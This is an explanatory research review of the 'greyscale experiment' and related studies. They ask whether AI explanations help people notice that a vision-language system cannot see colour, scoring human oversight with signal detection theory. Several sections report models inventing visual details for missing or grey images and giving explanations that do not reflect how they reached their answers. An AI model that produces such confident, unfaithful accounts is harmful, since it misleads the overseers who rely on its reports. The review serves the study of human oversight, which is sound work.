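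One reasonable defence of the stronger claim is that the scale may have hidden a real benefit, since ratings that average 4.48 out of 5 have little room to rise. The increase for Uni-NLX, which started lowest, fits this. But limited room to rise can't explain why both ratings on photographs fell.

The data do support the claim that explanations made failing systems look better and had no consistent effect on working ones. The average competence rating was 2.77 points higher in colour than in greyscale for the answer-only group, but only 2.25 points higher for the explanation group. Explanations therefore made people slightly worse at telling good performance from bad, which is a problem for an overseer even if the stronger claim is false.

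*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) makes a similar claim about newer systems, and its numbers should also be read carefully. Participants saw difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. They had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each participant judged whether eight answers were right, as four of them were, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and this table shows four of the groups.

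| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer is correct | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong ones by only 3.8. With about 100 judgements behind each percentage, 3.8 points is about four judgements and could easily be chance. The full reasoning left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. These results don't support the abstract's claim that one-sided explanations and reasoning increased acceptance of answers regardless of correctness. On these figures, explanations helped people a little, since the share of correct judgements rose from 53.8 per cent with no explanation to 58.3 per cent with the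 one-sided argument.

This is nearly the reverse of the greyscale result, where explanations raised ratings for wrong answers but not for right ones. But the two studies measured different things. Palod and colleagues tested whether people accepted answers they couldn't check, and participants accepted more than half of the wrong ones. In the greyscale experiment, people could check the answer by looking, so explanations had little chance to change whether they thought it was right. The explanations instead affected what people thought the system could do.

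The later study came closer to measuring mental models when it asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 83 per cent of the time for the one-sided arguments, the highest share for any type of explanation, and 56.5 per cent of the time for the full reasoning, the lowest. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered, so they could not have been a record of how R1 reached its answer.

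*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also examined what makes people rely on a model's answers. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, its main result was that explanations from the model increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. NLX-GPT's explanation about the yellow cylinder contained such an inconsistency. Participants in the greyscale experiment tended to reject answers of that kind, but they rejected them about as often when they saw no explanation.

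### Has anyone repeated it?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the greyscale experiment, either with the original systems or with current ones. The estimate of the effect's size therefore comes from one sample of 160 people and 128 items.

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest follow-up, and it cites the greyscale experiment as evidence that explanations can mislead. The study used newer systems (LLaVA-v1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o) and participants who, like a blind user of such a system, couldn't see the picture. Participants read a question, an answer and an explanation, then decided whether the answer was correct. Because the researchers planted no defect, the study can't show whether explanations reveal a missing ability. It also can't show how participants would have done without explanations, because every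 group saw them.

The study tested whether a warning about bad explanations helps. To compute visual fidelity, one of the scores that He and colleagues designed, a language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the picture, and a second model that can see the picture answers them. The score is the share of "yes" answers. Another score, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives. On one set of questions, showing participants the product of the two scores raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and cut the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points, compared with showing the explanation alone.

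Visual fidelity might have helped with some of the greyscale items. A checking model that had the colour picture could have reported that there was no yellow cylinder. But it would have approved "the trees are green" for the season photograph, because the trees really are green. If a broken camera had supplied the grey picture, as in the researchers' own comparison, the checking model would have received the same picture and might have made the same guesses.

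The greyscale experiment's explanations depended partly on whether a system can report the effect of a missing input. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) provides newer evidence on this from ten models that take images and text, two of them proprietary. The researchers withheld either the image or the text, asked each model whether having it would change the answer, and then restored it to check. They tested 80 combinations of model and test condition. Answers changed more often than the model had predicted in 78 of them, and no answers changed in the other two. On one set of problems, restoring the text changed up to 82 per cent of a model's answers.

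Models seldom reported that they had too little information to settle the question, but they were usually right when they did. These tests removed a whole type of input, a much larger loss than colour, and measured the models' statements without asking people to judge them. A repeat of the greyscale experiment with current models would still have to measure how often they mention the missing colour and how participants interpret this when they do.

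## What counts as noticing a limitation, and how is it measured?

Participants in the greyscale experiment rejected most of the wrong answers, but their ratings barely singled out colour. Whether they noticed the limitation therefore depends on how noticing is defined. Researchers score it in at least five ways, including detection and diagnosis. The table applies all five to a system that can't see colour.

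| What the person does | Example | How a study can score it |
|---|---|---|
| Spots a wrong answer | "That photograph wasn't taken in autumn" | Compare the judgement with the correct answer |
| Trusts the system less | Rates its competence 2 out of 5 | Compare ratings of the working and the weakened system |
| Names the missing ability | "It can't see colour" | Compare the diagnosis with what the researchers removed |
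| Predicts the next failure | "It will misjudge the ripe tomatoes but count the chairs" | Compare the prediction with the system's next answers |
| Acts on it | Checks answers about colour and accepts the rest | Count missed errors and needless checks |

People can do any of these without the others. Someone may lose trust in a system after three bad answers with no idea what caused them. Someone else may learn that the system does badly on fruit, and so predict its failures, without suspecting that colour is the problem. An overseer who has made the right diagnosis may still accept a doubtful answer because checking takes too long.

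Gaube and colleagues divide an overseer's work in a similar way. Before she can intervene, the overseer needs to have access to the relevant cues, detect them, and interpret them correctly. In the greyscale experiment, the colour picture gave participants the cue they needed and most of them detected the error, so any difficulty was in interpreting it. Participants had no opportunity to intervene.

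Asking people how well they understand AI doesn't measure any of the five. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found 16 scales of AI literacy, only three of which tested performance. The rest recorded what people believe about their own skill. A knowledge test has limits too, because a person may know that AI systems invent facts and still miss an invented fact in her own work.

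### Telling skill from suspicion

An overseer who rejects every answer catches every error, so researchers can't judge her by the errors she catches. They also need to know how often she rejects answers that are right. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, combines the two. When the task is to find errors, a hit is a wrong answer that the overseer calls wrong, and a false alarm is a right answer that she calls wrong. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then:

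d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 16 per cent becomes about −1. The first result, d′ ("dee prime"), is sensitivity, or how well the person tells wrong answers from right ones. A d′ of 0 means she can't tell them apart. The second, c, is the criterion, or how much evidence she needs before calling an answer wrong. A negative c means she readily calls answers wrong.

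Suppose two overseers each review 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Overseer B | 98 | 50 | 2.1 | −1.0 |

B catches 14 more errors mostly because she is more suspicious; she is hardly any better at telling errors from good answers. Her suspicion also leads her to reject half of the good answers. That may be the right policy when a missed error could kill someone, but a poor one when every rejection takes up an hour of a specialist's time.

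Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection theory to study oversight. The theory applies to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, once researchers have chosen a standard of fairness.

Separating sensitivity from the criterion matters because a system's design can change people's criterion while their accuracy stays about the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who received the system's recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Their criterion was 0.19 lower than that of people working alone, and 0.34 lower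 when an explanation came with the recommendation. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but were just as prone to the shift.

The criterion can also move towards rejection. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as overseers of restaurant recommendations, some of which broke exactly one of the customer's requirements. The models caught at least 99 per cent of these errors, regardless of how the recommendation was presented. But as the accompanying account of how the assistant had checked its work grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58 per cent of the correct recommendations to 96 per cent. A study that counted only hits would have rated that model as nearly perfect throughout. The result may not hold for people, since these overseers were AI systems.

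### How well did participants detect the wrong answers?

The d′ and c values in the next table were calculated for this report from counts that Sieker and colleagues published. Their own analysis did not use signal detection theory.

| Group | Wrong answers called wrong | Right answers called wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 1,129 of 1,279 (88.3%) | 82 of 1,280 (6.4%) | 2.71 | 0.17 |
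| Explanation | 1,157 of 1,279 (90.5%) | 59 of 1,279 (4.6%) | 2.99 | 0.19 |

For the answer-only group, z(0.883) is 1.19 and z(0.064) is −1.52, a difference of 2.71. Here, "I don't know" counts as not calling the answer wrong. Counting it as a rejection instead gives 2.6 and 2.9, so the choice has little effect on sensitivity.

Both groups detected wrong answers well. For comparison, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a d′ of 2.41 for people in their twenties and 2.32 for people in their thirties at telling AI-made portraits from real photographs. Those figures also come from counts pooled across participants. The tasks are very different, and checking whether a photograph shows summer is presumably easier than spotting a good fake.

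When some participants reject readily and others reluctantly, pooling their judgements usually gives a lower d′ than averaging their individual scores. The portrait study therefore also computed d′ for each person. This requires a correction, because a participant who catches every error has a hit rate of 100 per cent, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a judgement to each count. It has a large effect on perfect scores, reducing d′ from 5.50 to 3.41 for one AI model that caught every fake, but it leaves the greyscale figures almost unchanged because each cell has about 1,280 judgements.

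The rise from 2.7 to 3.0 is weak evidence that explanations helped people detect errors, because Sieker and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' judgements of correctness. They report a chi-squared value of 2.36 with two degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.67, but the p-value for those figures should be 0.31, which isn't significant either.

Even a high d′ in this experiment does not necessarily show that people noticed the AI's lack of colour vision. Only the greyscale items had wrong answers, so anyone who could check an answer against the picture could separate the two conditions without thinking about colour vision.

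### Did participants single out colour?

Measuring diagnosis needs a score that rises only when people blame colour more than the other abilities. One simple option is to average the ratings for shape, material and scene, then subtract the rating for colour. Sieker and colleagues did not compute this gap; it is calculated here from their published means. For NLX-GPT on the computer-generated scenes, the answer-only group's gap was:

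(2.08 + 1.94 + 1.97) / 3 − 1.69 = 0.31

A participant who rated the system 1 on every ability would score 0, while one who rated it 1 on colour and 5 on everything else would score 4, the maximum.

| System and pictures (greyscale condition) | Answer-only group | Explanation group |
|---|---|---|
| NLX-GPT, scenes | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Uni-NLX, scenes | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| NLX-GPT, photographs | 0.21 | 0.08 |
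| PJ-X, photographs | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| **Average, scenes** | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| **Average, photographs** | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| **Average of all four** | 0.26 | 0.37 |

In the colour condition, the same calculation gives −0.04 for the answer-only group and −0.03 for the explanation group. Participants did not generally rate colour below the other abilities, so the gaps in the greyscale condition probably reflect the defect.

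Explanations appeared to help a little on average, but they had opposite effects on the two kinds of picture. With explanations, the gap roughly doubled on the scenes and fell by half, to almost nothing, on the photographs. The gap on the scenes widened because explanations raised the average colour rating by about 0.3 points and the average of the other three ratings by about 0.7.

A stricter score compares colour with the lowest-rated other ability, since a correct diagnosis should put colour at the bottom. On the scenes, this score was 0.26 without explanations and 0.51 with them. On the photographs, it was about zero in both groups. Participants who saw photographs rated material as low as colour, or in some cases slightly lower, and most of the gap in the table came from their higher ratings for shape.

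These calculations are rough, partly because averaging and subtracting ratings assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. The scale is ordinal, so its numbers show only the order of the ratings, and moving from 1 to 2 may reflect a bigger change of mind than moving from 3 to 4.

Many ratings were also near the bottom of the scale. The answer-only group's median rating for colour was 1 for all four pairings of system and pictures, so half or more of those ratings could not have been lower. The group's ratings for the other abilities were low too, with medians between 1 and 2. A participant who strongly suspected that colour was the problem could hardly show it without rating another ability highly. Explanations raised the other ratings, which left more room for a gap between them and the colour rating. Some of the increase on the scenes may come from this extra room rather than from better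 diagnosis.

The judgements aren't independent, either, because each person rated many items. A participant who never rated any ability below 3 would have raised the averages with every item. Researchers usually handle this with a mixed-effects model, which accounts for differences between individual participants and items, as Benk and Miller did for their participants. Sieker and colleagues tested whether colour ratings differed from the others within each group, but not whether the gap differed between the groups. So no significance test supports the change from 0.26 to 0.37, or the opposite changes on scenes and photographs. Sieker and colleagues published their data, so someone could run one.

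An average also can't show how many people made the diagnosis. A gap of 0.37 could mean that nearly everyone faintly suspected colour, or that one judgement in eight put colour three points below the rest and the others showed no gap. A single overseer who marked colour down that sharply would be useful, but a whole team with only a faint suspicion might not be.

Asking people to name the fault would separate these cases. In their test of AI overseers, Chen and colleagues counted a "right-reason hit" when an overseer rejected a faulty recommendation and named the requirement that it broke. When the overseers rejected a faulty recommendation, they named the broken requirement 98 per cent of the time, so they were not rejecting recommendations out of general suspicion. In a greyscale experiment, a participant would do the equivalent by calling "fall" wrong and adding that the system seems not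 to see the green. Free-text reasons take longer to score than ratings, and researchers would have to agree on whether "it can't tell what grass looks like" counts.

### Predicting failures and ranking abilities

Two earlier studies of visual question answering measured people's mental models against the system's recorded performance instead of planting a defect.

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do explanations make VQA models more predictable to a human?*, asked people to predict how a system would answer a question about a picture. In one task, failure prediction, participants guessed whether the system would answer correctly. In the other, they guessed its exact answer. Each of the 280 participants saw 100 pictures, all paired with the same question, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some received feedback after every practice guess.

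| | Correct predictions of success or failure | Correct predictions of the exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| A simple rule | 58.3% (always predict success) | 31.4% (always give the system's commonest answer to that question) |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

These results need to be compared with the simple rules. Without feedback, people did only about four points better than a rule that always predicts success, and they did worse than the simple rule at guessing exact answers. Peh and colleagues face a similar problem in tests where candidates may use AI, because a candidate can submit the AI system's answer unchanged. They recommend measuring how often the best low-effort strategy succeeds on a question before using it.

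Feedback made a large difference, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no significant improvement from any of the three kinds of explanation they tried, including maps of the picture regions that the system relied on. This broadly agrees with the greyscale experiment, although in their study the explanations were visual and participants had to predict answers they had not yet seen.

Prediction is a demanding measure because it tests whether people can apply their understanding to new cases, but they can predict well without knowing the cause of a failure. The system usually answered "no" when asked whether it was raining, whatever the picture showed. A participant who learned this could predict many of its answers without knowing whether the cause was poor vision or unbalanced training data. Varying the questions would make this shortcut less useful. For example, researchers could give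 a system grey images, mix questions that need colour with questions that don't, and see whether people expect it to fail only on those that need colour.

*The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020) measured something closer to diagnosis, namely how well people could tell which types of question a system handled better or worse. Participants watched a system answer questions about images, which covered actions, attributes (such as colour), the identity of objects, and counting. After every four questions, one of each type, they ranked the types by how well the system handled them. The researchers then correlated these rankings with the system's real accuracy, where a correlation of 1 means a perfect match. The better of their two systems was 88 per cent accurate on actions, 87 on attributes, 72 on objects and 60 on counting.

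Each person saw 100 questions. Half the groups also saw maps of where the system's attention fell in the picture. For the weaker system, the final correlation was 0.76 without the maps and 0.81 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. For the better system, it was 0.61 without the maps and 0.92 with them.

That is the most favourable result for explanations among these studies, but it comes from only ten people per group. Both systems had the same order of abilities, from actions at the top to counting at the bottom, so a participant who already believed that AI systems count badly was more likely to rank the abilities correctly. A ranking also ignores the size of the differences. With four items, swapping two neighbours lowers a standard rank correlation from 1 to 0.8. A participant who put attributes above actions for the better system would therefore score 0.2 lower, even though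 the two abilities differed by less than two percentage points.

A ranking shows which types of question a system fails on, but not why. Removing an ability would help with this problem and with the head start. If Alipour and colleagues had also run their systems on grey pictures, questions about colour should have dropped in the true ranking, and the researchers could have checked whether participants ranked them lower too. Prior beliefs about counting would have affected both versions equally.

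### Scoring what people do

Signal detection theory also works for actions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines cases where a person's first decision differs from an AI system's recommendation. It counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. Studies of error detection apply these labels to rejection instead, so a low criterion indicates suspicion in those studies but trust in this one.

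In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) combined prediction and action in one task. Their 45 participants heard French speech, read an English machine translation, and chose which sentences to send to a professional translator. A separate program then used the resulting passage to answer a question. Participants earned up to 12 points if the program answered correctly and lost 6 if they had missed the sentence that misled it. Each request reduced the reward, so for a four-sentence passage, one request left 9 points, two left 6, and four left none.

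Under this scoring, a participant could finish above zero only by knowing roughly where the system fails. The researchers chose 11 of the 16 passages because a translation error led to a wrong answer, and the other five because the translation was sound. Someone who accepted everything would earn 60 points on the sound passages and lose 66 on the others, for a total of −6. Someone who sent everything to the professional would finish on zero.

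Han and colleagues also tracked regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the one a participant earned. Regret fell during the task for people with intermediate or fluent French, who got better at picking out the one sentence that mattered. It rose for people with only basic French because they became more cautious and requested more sentences to avoid the penalty, without learning much about where the system fails.

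People's actions depend on the stakes as well as on their mental model of the system. On a four-sentence passage, a request deducts 3 points but protects against a loss of 18, because a serious error turns a gain of 12 into a loss of 6. A participant who suspects one sentence should request a translation of it if she thinks the chance of a serious error is above one in six. If the penalty were 12 points instead of 6, the threshold would fall to one in eight, and she would request more translations even though her beliefs about the system were the same. Researchers therefore can't infer her beliefs from her actions unless they also know the penalty for each mistake.

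## Why did the explanations not reveal that the system could not see colour?

The explanations probably did not reveal the problem for two reasons. The systems had learned to write what a person would say about a colour picture, so their explanations contained little sign that the colour was missing. People also tend to judge an AI system's abilities together, which makes it hard to single one out even when the evidence points to it. The greyscale experiment can't show how much each reason contributed, because no participant saw an explanation that reported the loss of colour.

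### Learning to explain from people who can see

Sieker and colleagues trained each system on colour pictures, each with a question, an answer and an example explanation. In training of this kind, a system learns to give a high probability to each word of the example, given the picture, the question and the words so far. It does so by minimising a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σ log P(next word | earlier words, question, picture)

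This formula does not reward a system for reporting what it used. If people usually explain "summer" by saying that the grass is green, the system can learn to write "green" after "the grass is" without looking at the grass. This shortcut adds almost no error during training, because the grass in the pictures usually is green. The people who wrote the examples could also see colour, so the systems had no examples to imitate of explanations written without it.

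Sieker and colleagues suggest that the systems guessed colours from the question or from the general context, such as green for trees. Training on the computer-generated scenes did not prevent this, even though the example explanations for those scenes systematically mention colour. It may have made such guesses more common, since a system trained on thousands of explanations with colour words will tend to produce colour words.

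The probe experiments showed that even a grey picture gives clues to an object's usual colour. Chen and colleagues compared the colour predicted by the probe with the object predicted by a second probe. For four of the five vision encoders they tested, including CLIP, the predicted colour was the usual colour of the predicted object roughly 55 to 65 per cent of the time. This includes cases where the predicted object was wrong, so if an encoder represents a grey lime as a lemon, the predicted colour will tend to be yellow. A participant who then read that the lime was yellow couldn't tell whether the system had failed to see the colour or mistaken the fruit.

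### One string or two steps

One might expect more faithful explanations from a system that writes its answer and explanation as a single string, the approach that *NLX-GPT* (2022) proposed, than from PJ-X's two steps, because the same network does both jobs. But the same equation describes both designs:

P(answer, explanation | picture, question) = P(answer | picture, question) × P(explanation | picture, question, answer)

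PJ-X uses one model for the answer and another for the explanation, while NLX-GPT uses a single model for both. Both systems produce the answer first, so the explanation can't have influenced it. Once NLX-GPT has written "the answer is fall because", it only has to continue with words that suit a picture of trees and the word "fall". People presumably mention things like dry grass when they explain why a picture shows autumn.

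The single string may make the explanation fit the answer better, and participants rated PJ-X lowest on this fit. But an answer and its explanation can fit perfectly because both come from the same wrong guess.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the answer may not follow from that reasoning. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked five models to state how much of a drawing must be red before the object counts as red, then showed them partly coloured line drawings. In one case GPT-5 mini set the threshold at 50 per cent, described the apple's pixels as mostly white, and answered "red". It broke its own rule nearly 60 per cent of the time for objects with a strong typical colour.

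The 173 people who did the same task also called drawings coloured when the coloured area was below the threshold they had stated. The researchers attribute this to people's known tendency to overestimate how much of a shape is filled in. That tendency does not explain the models' answers, because the models could estimate the coloured area accurately.

### Do newer models guess less?

Some of the drawings in that study had no colour, so they are roughly equivalent to the grey pictures. When asked what colour the object in the image was, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B named a colour in 15 to 25 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 never did, and neither did the human participants. No model named a colour for an uncoloured geometric shape, so the wrong answers evidently came from knowledge of the objects.

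A capable model can therefore avoid guessing, at least when the question is about colour and the drawing is plainly blank. "What season is it?" is a harder test because it does not direct attention to colour.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the image entirely. They call an answer a "mirage" if it describes an image nobody supplied, without expressing uncertainty or mentioning that the image is missing. To measure how often this happens, they wrote 200 questions across 20 categories, including "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to models with no image attached. They then used GPT-5 to check each answer for doubt or mention of the missing image.

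mirage rate = 100% − share of answers that mention a missing image or express uncertainty

The average rate was above 60 per cent for every leading model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. When asked about a tissue slide that didn't exist, GPT-5 identified it as kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as heart muscle, and both gave suitable anatomical details. Adding an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, as evaluations commonly do, raised most models' rates to between 90 and 100 per cent.

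The rate also depends on the interface. The same companies' chat interfaces produced fewer mirages than the programming interfaces in the main tests, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question raised the rate in the chat interfaces to a similar level.

A second measure compares how well a model does on a benchmark with and without the pictures:

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

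The mirage score is a model's accuracy without images as a percentage of its accuracy with them. Across four models and six benchmarks, the average mirage score was 70 to 80 per cent. GPT-5.1, for example, correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (47.9 per cent) in the MMMU-Pro benchmark without seeing any images. With images, it answered 76.0 per cent correctly, so its mirage score was 63 per cent.

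These scores should be compared with what random guessing would earn. Each MMMU-Pro question has four options, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time and earn a mirage score of 33. On another benchmark, which consists of yes-or-no questions, a model that got 75 per cent right with images would score 67 by guessing without them. GPT-5.1 still did far better than chance on MMMU-Pro, partly because the questions contain clues and partly because some may have leaked into its training data.

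In the mirage study, Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual details that models gave when they had a picture and those they invented without one. A fluent explanation full of visual detail is therefore poor evidence that a system saw anything.

The problem is harder to spot when there is a picture, as there was in the greyscale experiment. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that nobody can identify such a case from the output alone, and finds likely ones by comparing a model's responses with and without the image. Sieker's team could similarly compare responses to the colour and grey versions, but their participants saw only one answer to each question, so they could not notice that "green" appeared in both versions.

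Training can reduce mirages. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a method that eliminated them for blank images. Most of the remaining mirages involved a real image of the right kind, but the wrong one for the question. The trained models also refused some valid images. A grey photograph is probably closer to a mismatched image than to a blank one, because it is real and relevant and lacks only part of what the question requires.

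### Can a model tell what it is missing?

An explanation can reveal a missing input only if the system can report how the loss affects its answers. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* found that models underestimated this effect in 78 of 80 settings. In one task, a model named a film's genres from the plot summary alone. It also had to say which genres it would give if it had the poster, and whether the summary was enough to settle the question.

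Predicted change is the share of cases in which a model predicted that its answer would change, and actual change is the share in which the answer did change when the researchers gave the model both inputs. The ten models were GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open models with 2 to 35 billion parameters. The table shows the median for each of the four tasks.

| Task | The two inputs | Predicted change | Actual change |
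|---|---|---|---|
| Name a film's genres | Plot summary, poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Decide whether a function is even or odd | Formula, graph | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Find the maximum flow through a network | Table of numbers, drawing | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Answer a question about a driving scene | Two sets of three camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |

The film figure is large, but the answers on that task were unstable. An answer counted as changed if the model added or dropped a single genre. Asking the open models to report on themselves changed more than half of their answers, even when the inputs were the same. When the researchers removed that effect by using the same plain prompt for both answers, the median change for the open models was still about 61 per cent. Some of that change was presumably due to the instability of the answers rather than the missing input.

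The two mathematical tasks are more like the greyscale experiment. The text and the picture contain the same information, so a model that read both equally well would be right to predict no change. But nearly all the models did better with text than with pictures, by a median of 14 percentage points on functions and 32 on networks. Their predictions barely reflected this weakness in reading pictures.

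The wording of the prompt considerably affected how much change the models predicted. The standard version told models to repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing, and said this was the expected response in that case. When the researchers removed that sentence for two of the larger open models, the median predicted change on films rose from 10.3 to 32.0 per cent, still below the actual change of 68.8 per cent. Across four alternative wordings, actual change was higher than predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons, equal in 8 and lower in 4.

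Models' explanations did sometimes identify the evidence correctly. In the driving task, when a model attributed its answer to just one set of cameras, that set contained the relevant view 97 per cent of the time. The task had only 55 questions, and naming the relevant view doesn't prove that the model used it. But the result suggests that models are better at identifying useful evidence they have than at identifying the effect of evidence they lack, which is what an explanation for a grey picture requires.

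### People expect an AI's abilities to rise and fall together

Even a clear sign that the system was colour-blind would help only if people changed their judgement of its colour vision and not of its other abilities. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues studied how far people judge an AI system's abilities separately in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023). In January 2023, 203 online workers in the United States each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was either an AI system or another person.

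Two thirds of the participants then saw the real scores. The researchers chose language models that scored about as well as the human partners on each topic, so any difference in how participants judged the two had to come from the participants.

Participants who received no feedback expected an AI partner to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did, but a human partner to get only 0.8 more. Feedback narrowed this difference, but after 16 sets, participants with a high-scoring partner still rated an AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate human.

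The researchers tested whether people thought of their partner as having one general ability or several. They modelled each estimate as depending on the partner's perceived ability minus the perceived difficulty of the questions, using either a single ability or a separate one for each of the four topics. The version with four abilities predicted participants' later estimates better, so people did judge their partner topic by topic. But their estimates of an AI partner's four abilities were much more strongly correlated with one another than their estimates of a human partner's.

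The effect was clearest with low-scoring AI partners. After the first round of feedback, participants lowered their estimates by similar amounts on all four topics. Disappointment about one subject led them to lower their estimates even for mathematics and video games, where they had already underestimated the AI.

The same habit could explain why every rating fell when the systems received grey pictures. A participant who sees a wrong answer about yellow cylinders may also become less confident that the system can recognise metal. It could also explain why explanations raised every rating. When an explanation correctly mentions a cube, a participant may become more confident that the system can recognise colour as well as shape.

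Kelly and colleagues did not test explanations, though. Their participants judged trivia scores, at a time when few people had much experience with chatbots. They also followed one partner throughout, while participants in the greyscale experiment rated a mixture of systems. People may now be either more or less likely to judge each of an AI's abilities separately.

### What people take from an explanation

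*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found, as mentioned earlier, that explanations make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and their co-authors recruited 308 people in the United States to answer eight difficult two-option questions each, with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Each participant saw all eight combinations of a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources, so Theta was right half the time. The last column of the table shows participants' own accuracy, averaged over Theta's right and wrong answers.

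| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When participants saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not guaranteed in ordinary use.

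Explanations also made people more satisfied with Theta's answers, right or wrong. On a seven-point scale, participants' rating of how well Theta had justified its answer rose from 2.6 to 5.5 for right answers and from 2.8 to 5.5 for wrong ones. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer fell from 65 to 28 per cent. This is a drawback when diagnosing a fault, because asking further questions is the obvious way to find out what a system can't do.

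Participants were more cautious when an explanation contradicted itself, agreeing with 69.7 per cent of those wrong answers, compared with 83.3 per cent when the explanation was consistent. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The researchers had not planted these contradictions, and with only three of them, something else about the questions could account for part of the difference.

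A contradiction can make people doubt an answer without showing them which ability is missing. Participants also had no contradiction to notice in an explanation like "the trees are green", because it was consistent with the colour picture they were looking at.

Before the main experiment, the researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked how they interpreted its responses. Nine thought the responses described somewhat faithfully how ChatGPT had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea. If participants in the greyscale experiment thought like the nine, they would have taken "the trees are green" as evidence that the system had seen green. Raising the colour rating would then have been reasonable, although the assumption behind it was false.

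### Would a faithful explanation have worked?

The greyscale results give some evidence that people can use an explanation when it exposes the fault. With computer-generated scenes, a guessed colour could be visibly wrong, and explanations widened the gap between the colour rating and the other ratings. With photographs, where a guess such as green trees usually matched the picture, explanations narrowed the gap. If people could not separate one ability from another, explanations should not have helped with the scenes either. However, the two kinds of picture differed in other ways, including how often the questions named a colour.

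Other results suggest that the explanations' content was only part of the problem. Participants noticed that the explanations for grey pictures were bad but still gave the systems some credit for them.

Sieker and colleagues could test only the explanations that these systems produced. Their result is good evidence against explanations of that kind, but we can conclude little from it about faithful explanations, which the systems had not learned to give.

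Even a faithful explanation might not be enough to reveal the problem. If it mentioned only shadows, participants would have to notice that colour was missing. An explanation such as "I can't tell the colours apart, so I counted every large shiny object" would be much more useful. It would also tell participants what was wrong, so the experiment would test whether they believed it and kept their other ratings steady.

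The trivia experiment suggests that such an explanation would help, but only partly. Participants saw the AI's real scores on each of four topics, which is about as faithful as information about a system can be. They used the scores to judge the AI's ability on each topic separately, but after four rounds their estimates still varied less across topics than its real abilities did.

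## What can this design show, and what can it not?

The main strength of the greyscale design is that the researchers know what caused the errors. The question, the scene and the trained network are the same for both versions of a picture, so if the answer changes, the conversion to grey is almost certainly the cause.

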